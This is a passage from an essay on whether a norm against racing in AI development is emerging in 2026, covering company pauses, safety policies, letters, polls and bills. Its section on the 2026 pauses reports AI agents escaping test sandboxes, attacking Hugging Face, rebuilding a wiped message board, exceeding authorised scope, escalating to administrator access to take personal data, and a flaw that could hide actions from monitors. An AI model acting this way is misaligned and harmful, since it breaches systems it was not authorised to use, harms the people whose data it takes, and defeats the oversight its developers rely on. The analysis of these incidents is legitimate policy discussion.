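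Anthropic had kept the promise in May 2025, when it introduced stronger safeguards at what it calls a reasonable cost. It then rewrote the policy before its models reached the levels at which it expected the cost to become much higher. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes a situation in which a careful company stops while careless ones continue and set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

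The new policy makes conditional promises instead. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is under control. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures, delaying if necessary. In the game with stigma, Anthropic has switched from being careful whatever its rivals do to copying what they do. Two companies with this policy could restrain each other if each could see the other's precautions, but Anthropic expects to often lack the information to judge them. It would also stop delaying once it no longer believed it had a significant lead, and leading American companies are usually only a few months apart.

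People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Someone who helped shape the original policy writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal. A commenter there replied that a promise to delay "if needed" would be an odd way of saying "unless our rivals carry on". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some stopped trusting any laboratory's promises. Customers did not seem to be put off, as Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives quarterly revenue growth of 145 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, just after the policy changed.

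### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself.) Over the next five months OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted or postponed several kinds of work:

| Date | Action | Length | Trigger | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
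| August | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Anthropic interrupted some of its own work |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
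| 20 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date known | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Anthropic released two models on 9 November |
| November | Anthropic postponed training its next model until January | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic | OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October |
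| 30 November | Anthropic adopted a wait before using a new frontier model to help build better ones | 14 days for each model | Concern about AI improving itself | No rival is known to have copied it |

Security failures explain most of what OpenAI did. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's two-week pause together with new security controls. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN-mandated panel's account of what had gone wrong. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until July. When OpenAI wiped a message board its agents had been using, they built another within days of the tests restarting. A company that cannot contain its agents has reason to stop whether or not anyone disapproves. OpenAI also had legal reasons to stop, since its agents had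 entered another company's systems. It has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The September pause followed another escape. OpenAI assigned teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, but had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Criticism may have influenced how much OpenAI published, but the company appears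 to have paused training to fix technical problems.

Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a poor product and could expose its maker to lawsuits, so ordinary commercial caution would also have favoured shelving it. Anthropic's August halt has a similarly plain explanation. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes one incident in which a model found a stored password, became an administrator and obtained someone's personal data. A company would have reason to stop such tests even without a norm against racing.

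### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model is the best candidate for restraint that went beyond repairing a failure. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions, and to protect its weights, the numbers needed to copy it.

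The delay was probably a real sacrifice for Anthropic. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects, and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when American rivals are so close together. By his estimate, Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, so the delay would give up a smaller part of the lead over them.

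However, outsiders cannot check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its precautions are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's stock-market prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

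The prospectus cited theft of weights and other intellectual property as a commercial reason for the delay. A thief who copied the weights would have Anthropic's most valuable product without paying to develop it. The company also had to consider its legal exposure. It warned investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

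The stock-market listing complicates Anthropic's motives. The company published its prospectus on 26 October, its shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct on 30 November. The shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. A reputation for caution may help Anthropic sell both shares and software. If so, approval would reward restraint, but it would also reward the appearance of restraint, which outsiders can hardly distinguish from actual restraint.

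Disapproval may have influenced Amodei because he had publicly urged the industry to slow down in September. Starting the next training run on schedule might then have looked hypocritical. Landmine campaigners used the same kind of inconsistency against American officials. But no published document shows that embarrassment changed the schedule.

In a smaller step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. The rule exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides what falls under that exemption. Commercial timing does not easily explain the wait, since it delays useful work, but two weeks is a small sacrifice. The wait also supports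 Amodei's proposal for a law that would make every leading company wait longer.

### Money already committed

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investment limits a company's freedom to slow down. Part of the money has already gone into data centres, and investors priced the rest on the assumption of rapid progress. A company that pauses while the others continue could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. They cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

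Other totals differ because some contracts are easier to cancel than others. Yeni Safak reports that Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business, which is nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which probably includes contracts that Anthropic could still cancel.

Under one of its largest contracts, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). At that rate, six weeks costs about $4.3 billion. Anthropic could still postpone a training run without leaving the computers idle, because it can use them to serve customers and needs those sales to meet its contracts. But selling gets harder the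 longer it delays new models, since more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic can therefore probably afford a delay of weeks much more easily than one of years.

Anthropic's founders have some room to choose restraint. A special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them. The company also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious rivals, which should make it harder for investors to claim later that it misled them. But thezvi reads the same document as making clear that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI takes over the work of improving AI.

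As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish who can stop a project, whether anyone has ever used or tested that power, and how long it spends building a system compared with checking it. They do not ask companies to slow down at this stage, and they think one company could publish this alone with little competitive disadvantage. Such a record would have let outsiders compare Anthropic's November delay with its earlier plans. It would also show who had given in to financial pressure, though it would not remove that pressure.

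### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei's theory is that one careful company can make the others more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The same can happen with customers and the media. This is closer to the rewards in Han and colleagues' models than to stigma, because a careful company gains staff whom its rivals also want.

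No independent study seems to have tested this claim, and Amodei does not name the practices or the companies. The spread of safety frameworks offers some indirect evidence. Anthropic says that its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, which they did three and eight months later, respectively. But government requests could explain much of this spread. The British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul.

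A better example is from September 2026, when Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promptly committed OpenAI to the same step. OpenAI was responding to a rival's specific offer, though after the Hugging Face attack it also had its own reasons to invite scrutiny. According to thezvi, the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

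Companies can also copy each other's exceptions. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its own promises depend on competitors. There is no evidence that Anthropic was copying OpenAI, but both companies were responding to the same competition. The recruits' stories may also be misleading because, as thezvi notes, candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with their choice.

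The main objection is that a company has to race to lead by example. Amodei concedes that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. He thinks its record justifies the strategy overall, since Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead several times. He also says the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. thezvi thinks this weakens the case for leading, because Anthropic could set an example from second place without pushing the frontier as hard. The disagreement depends on how much influence a company would lose by falling behind, and on whether the practices it spreads are good enough to offset the extra speed.

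Both sides can cite evidence from history. According to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, Amodei and other safety researchers at OpenAI trained progressively larger language models before they founded Anthropic, and helped to show that performance improved predictably with size. That discovery encouraged the whole industry to build bigger models. But Anthropic later delayed the first version of its chatbot Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was, as Amodei recalled in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series*. The delay did not prevent a rush, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was on sale, and other companies hurried to catch up.

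### Pressure from staff

If companies change their practices to attract researchers, the researchers they employ should also be able to change those practices. The 2018 revolt by Google employees is the clearest success, since it ended a contract and produced a promise that lasted more than six years. But staff do not always push for caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many also had a financial interest in his return, because they had been about to sell shares at a high price.

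Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The same month, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Public embarrassment quickly led the company to release them from those agreements, but it had no visible effect on how fast OpenAI trained models.

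On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He accused the laboratories of racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who tests Anthropic's alignment methods and stayed at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

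Amodei published his first essay on slowing down four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation might have prompted or hastened it, but concern among staff was already widespread. More than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, had signed a July letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The signatories did not threaten to stop work themselves.

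A collective refusal would put much more pressure on a company than one employee's refusal. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and could replace one pretraining researcher, but could not easily replace several hundred. The stock market listing could make a collective refusal more likely, because employees who can sell their shares can better afford to resign, or less likely, because those who still hold shares lose money if the company falls behind. So far, far more people have left capability research because management transferred them to safety and security work than because they resigned.

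## Letters, polls and bills: whether the AI race is losing legitimacy

Executives and researchers who want AI to advance more slowly mostly say that no company can slow down alone. A norm against racing would require governments, voters and colleagues to stop accepting this as an excuse for hurrying. Many more people in the industry have criticised the race since 2023, but neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down.

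### How officials and companies talk about the race

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the proposal alongside President Trump's slogan "whoever wins AI, wins". The Manhattan Project is an awkward model because it continued after the rival German programme had ceased to be a threat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

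Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024 and found three recurring ideas that companies and senators used to justify haste: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia said the genie was out of the bottle, an image Senator Cory Booker had also used. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said he did not think a pause was going to happen and compared AI to a gold rush. Leach chose these passages as illustrations and did not count how often each idea came up, so the study does not show how many senators relied on them.

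People who believe that nobody can stop AI see no point in any agreement, but people who believe that a rival must not win might accept one that also bound the rival.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes how companies and officials used the fear of losing to China to argue against regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the American government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban's supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed it. Abiri replies that giving up safety rules gains very little, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. But a government that sees its lead shrinking may also conclude that it has to move faster.

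It is unclear whether China is in the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 supports this view, since it sets targets for using AI throughout the economy rather than for building the most powerful system. But a 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have named AGI or superintelligence as their goal. Outsiders know little about what Chinese leaders say in private. American talk of winning may lead those leaders to start racing if they believe it.

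### Three letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

The institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories were much more varied, including Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, who had advised Obama and Biden, and Prince Harry. They put the burden of proof on the developers, as landmine campaigners had done with armies. They also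 objected to a particular product rather than to speed, which gave them a somewhat clearer position to defend.

The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the industry and had 1,171 signatories by the end of that month, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several founders of Anthropic. They asked the American government only for help in developing tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

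The signatories in 2023 were mostly outsiders who wanted laboratories to stop at once, while those in 2026 were insiders who wanted a way to slow down later. The insiders' demand was weaker, but an admission from people who profit from the race is harder to dismiss than a warning from a professor. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Andreoni's experiments suggest that this kind of shared knowledge can matter.

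The staff letter also includes the usual excuse for racing, that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure is a reason to want an agreement, but they can also cite it to justify racing without one.

### Proposals for pacing

Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies and cooperation between countries. Martin, a former Treasury official, writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that AI should slow down. He attributes the sudden attention to the Hugging Face attack, clearer evidence of misuse and accumulating warnings, and notes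 that AI shares fell that week. He thinks the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will too.

A law could supply that assurance. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his second essay of 30 November, wrote that only law could secure widespread compliance. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block a dangerous release. According to Lotz, Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further, but he calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

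Amodei's most direct limit on pace is a compulsory wait before a company uses a new frontier model to help build its successor. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the essay, reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. A wait is easier to define than a speed limit, though inspectors would still have to decide which uses counted as safety research. It would also set leaders back more than followers. If Chinese companies are six to twelve months behind, a 60-to-90-day wait that delayed progress by its full length would erase between a sixth and a half of the American lead each time. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

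A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insists that companies must keep building smarter AI. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold.

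OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to set the thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one quarter has a perplexity of 4, so a lower number means better prediction. One advantage of perplexity is that it is a single number. OpenAI has promised to publish its own progress, even though the information is commercially sensitive.

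But perplexity depends on the text chosen for the test and on how each model divides text into pieces, so rivals would have to measure it the same way. Later training and better tools can also make a model much better at practical tasks without improving its perplexity. OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and who would enforce it.

Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI as preferring an ecosystem of many successful companies to "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". OpenAI had warned about China's progress twenty months earlier. The new wording may mean that "race" has become an embarrassing word in the industry, but OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares, which gives it commercial reasons to sound responsible.

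### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" in a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Sanders argued against merely slowing AI development, saying that a driver heading for a cliff should brake rather than ease off the accelerator.

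Much would depend on how the bill defines superintelligence. The press release describes it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. But a summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) also includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Prosecutors might argue that some existing models meet this definition. With a severe penalty and a vague definition, juries could be reluctant to convict, as they were in duelling cases in Britain.

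The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress and that several current employees of AI companies endorsed it. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

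The choice between Sanders's position and Amodei's depends on whether careful engineering can make the risk small. Amodei says it can, but Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is wrong, extra weeks of safety work would postpone a disaster without making it much less likely, and a ban would make more sense.

### What binds anyone

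Governments have so far preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise by the companies to police themselves, while Trump called it "morally binding". Four days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its own statement, China called the dialogue simply an AI dialogue, according to The Express Tribune.

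| Measure | What it contains | Legal force by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Developers can share models with the government before release | Voluntary |
| US–China dialogue, September | Talks and a channel for incidents | Sets no limit on either country |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Not passed |
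| Amodei's principles, November | Audits, evaluators and a 60–90 day wait | Proposal for a law |
| OpenAI's principles, November | Capability thresholds and limits relative to people | Proposal for shared standards |

ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the June order and adds that ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up other AI bills. California has a binding law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York has passed a similar one. Neither state limits how fast a company may develop AI.

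A law in one country would not restrain its rivals abroad. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt. His plan would prohibit training runs above a certain amount of computing. Inspectors could find such runs relatively easily by monitoring a few large data centres, because a run may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, whereas a finished model can run on a handful.

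The threshold would also have to fall over time, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 every year. After two years, a developer might need between a ninth and 1/3,600 of the original amount. The plan would therefore have to restrict some research as well, which is much harder to inspect.

### What the public objects to

Polls show widespread unease about AI, but most are not about racing. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Someone might be more concerned because of job losses or fake videos and have no opinion about how fast laboratories develop AI.

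In a survey that spring, Gallup asked about speed more directly. Respondents chose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, so it had little reason to exaggerate support for caution. But the question combined safety with data security, which many people care about for other reasons, and did not mention what China would do in the meantime.

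In another 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. This result is closer to a judgement on the race itself, but the institute campaigns for a ban and chose the answer options.

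People who oppose data centres often worry about electricity bills, water and noise rather than the AI race, and might be satisfied if the company built somewhere else. In a 2025 poll by Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby and 42 per cent said they would oppose one. Local opponents may still slow AI more than people who dislike the race do, because a local council can refuse permission. Data Center Watch, a research project, estimated in March 2025 that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects.

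These polls predate the Hugging Face attack and the calls for a slowdown. Martin describes a broad shift in public opinion in 2026 but gives no figures. A new poll would need careful wording. As in the surveys about a nuclear strike on Iran, answers probably depend on the alternatives offered, especially on whether the question says that China would slow down too.

### The case for carrying on

Trump refused to slow down because he believes China would catch up. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. His argument is stronger against restraint by one country alone than against a verified agreement, which would limit both sides. He has not said why he would reject such an agreement.

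Others suspect the companies' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a small AI company, made a similar charge after Amodei's second essay. He argued that only rich companies could afford the lawyers, and that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials in charge.

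Compulsory audits tend to favour large companies, because the paperwork costs small ones proportionally more. That criticism applies less to the compulsory wait, which would mainly restrict companies at the frontier and give the rest time to catch up. The motives of those who support or oppose a rule aren't enough to show whether it is good. Boeing would have profited from a supersonic race, and Genentech from looser rules on DNA, but that didn't show who was right about the danger.

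China's government called the American appeals fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given it some grounds for suspicion, because he asked for global cooperation in the same essay in which he warned that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world. He has also long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese officials may see a request to slow down from someone who wants to keep them behind much as the Japanese admirals saw the 5:5:3 ratio.

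Delay could also lead to more deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued in a 2026 paper that people alive today might reasonably accept a substantial risk from superintelligence if it could cure diseases and slow ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and many of them would have a better chance if such medicine arrived sooner. But he suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when safety work would be most useful.

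His argument gives less weight to people not yet born, and it depends on AI delivering cures that nobody can guarantee. But it challenges the assumption that delay is the cautious choice for everyone. It is much weaker against a short pause at a dangerous stage than against an indefinite ban.

### Whether to shame the developers

Most of these proposals spare the people who build AI. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks the public should stigmatize them. In a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that a moral backlash could slow AGI faster than legislation. If people came to see AGI research as reckless and shameful, talented students would choose other careers, investors and business partners would keep away, and researchers would have to explain themselves to friends and family. This would require no new law or treaty, and disapproval could spread across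 borders.

Scott Alexander had made much of the opposing case on Astral Codex Ten a year earlier. People worried about AI risk were on friendly terms with the leading laboratories, and some of them worked there. A hostile campaign could end that cooperation and the influence that came with it. It might also slow the laboratories that cared most about safety and help those that cared least.

The arms industry's record partly supports both men. Stigma seems to push some companies out of disreputable businesses, but as Hanwha's sale showed, it can leave the work to others who care less about their reputation. A similar effect among researchers would be worrying, because those with the strongest consciences would leave first and people unbothered by disapproval would replace them.

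The July 2026 letter complicates Miller's proposal. Over a thousand developers publicly asked for a way to slow down, and fewer might have done so if campaigners had treated them all as villains. But most of the signatories kept their jobs and went on building AI, so a critic could say that the letter let them feel responsible without giving anything up. Campaigners could instead condemn particular acts, such as releasing a model before completing promised tests. Researchers could then regain respect by changing what they do, as West Germany could. Condemning the whole profession would deny them that chance.

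### How far the norm has developed

In Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle, a norm against racing in AI is still emerging. It has norm entrepreneurs, organisations that support them and some influential converts, but no government has accepted a limit on pace. The United States and China are both critical states, since either could keep the race going alone. There has been no cascade among companies either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after its leaders agreed that AI should slow down.

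A weaker norm, that developers should take adequate care, is more established. The companies that signed the White House accord publicly accepted that a developer should submit to outside audits, and none of them now defends building superintelligence without safeguards. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. The disagreement within the industry is increasingly of the first kind, over what counts as adequate care. Trump's is of the second kind, because he rejects the idea that the country should slow down at all.

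Public statements cannot show whether disapproval has changed any decision. Minutes from a company's board might show that directors gave up an advantage because they expected condemnation. Dulles's complaints provided this kind of evidence for the atomic bomb. Repeated polls with the same wording could show whether the events of 2026 turned people against the race. Evidence on whether any company has lost recruits, customers or investors because it hurried would also help. Amodei says that being careful helps companies attract recruits, but nobody has published comparable evidence that hurrying drives them away.
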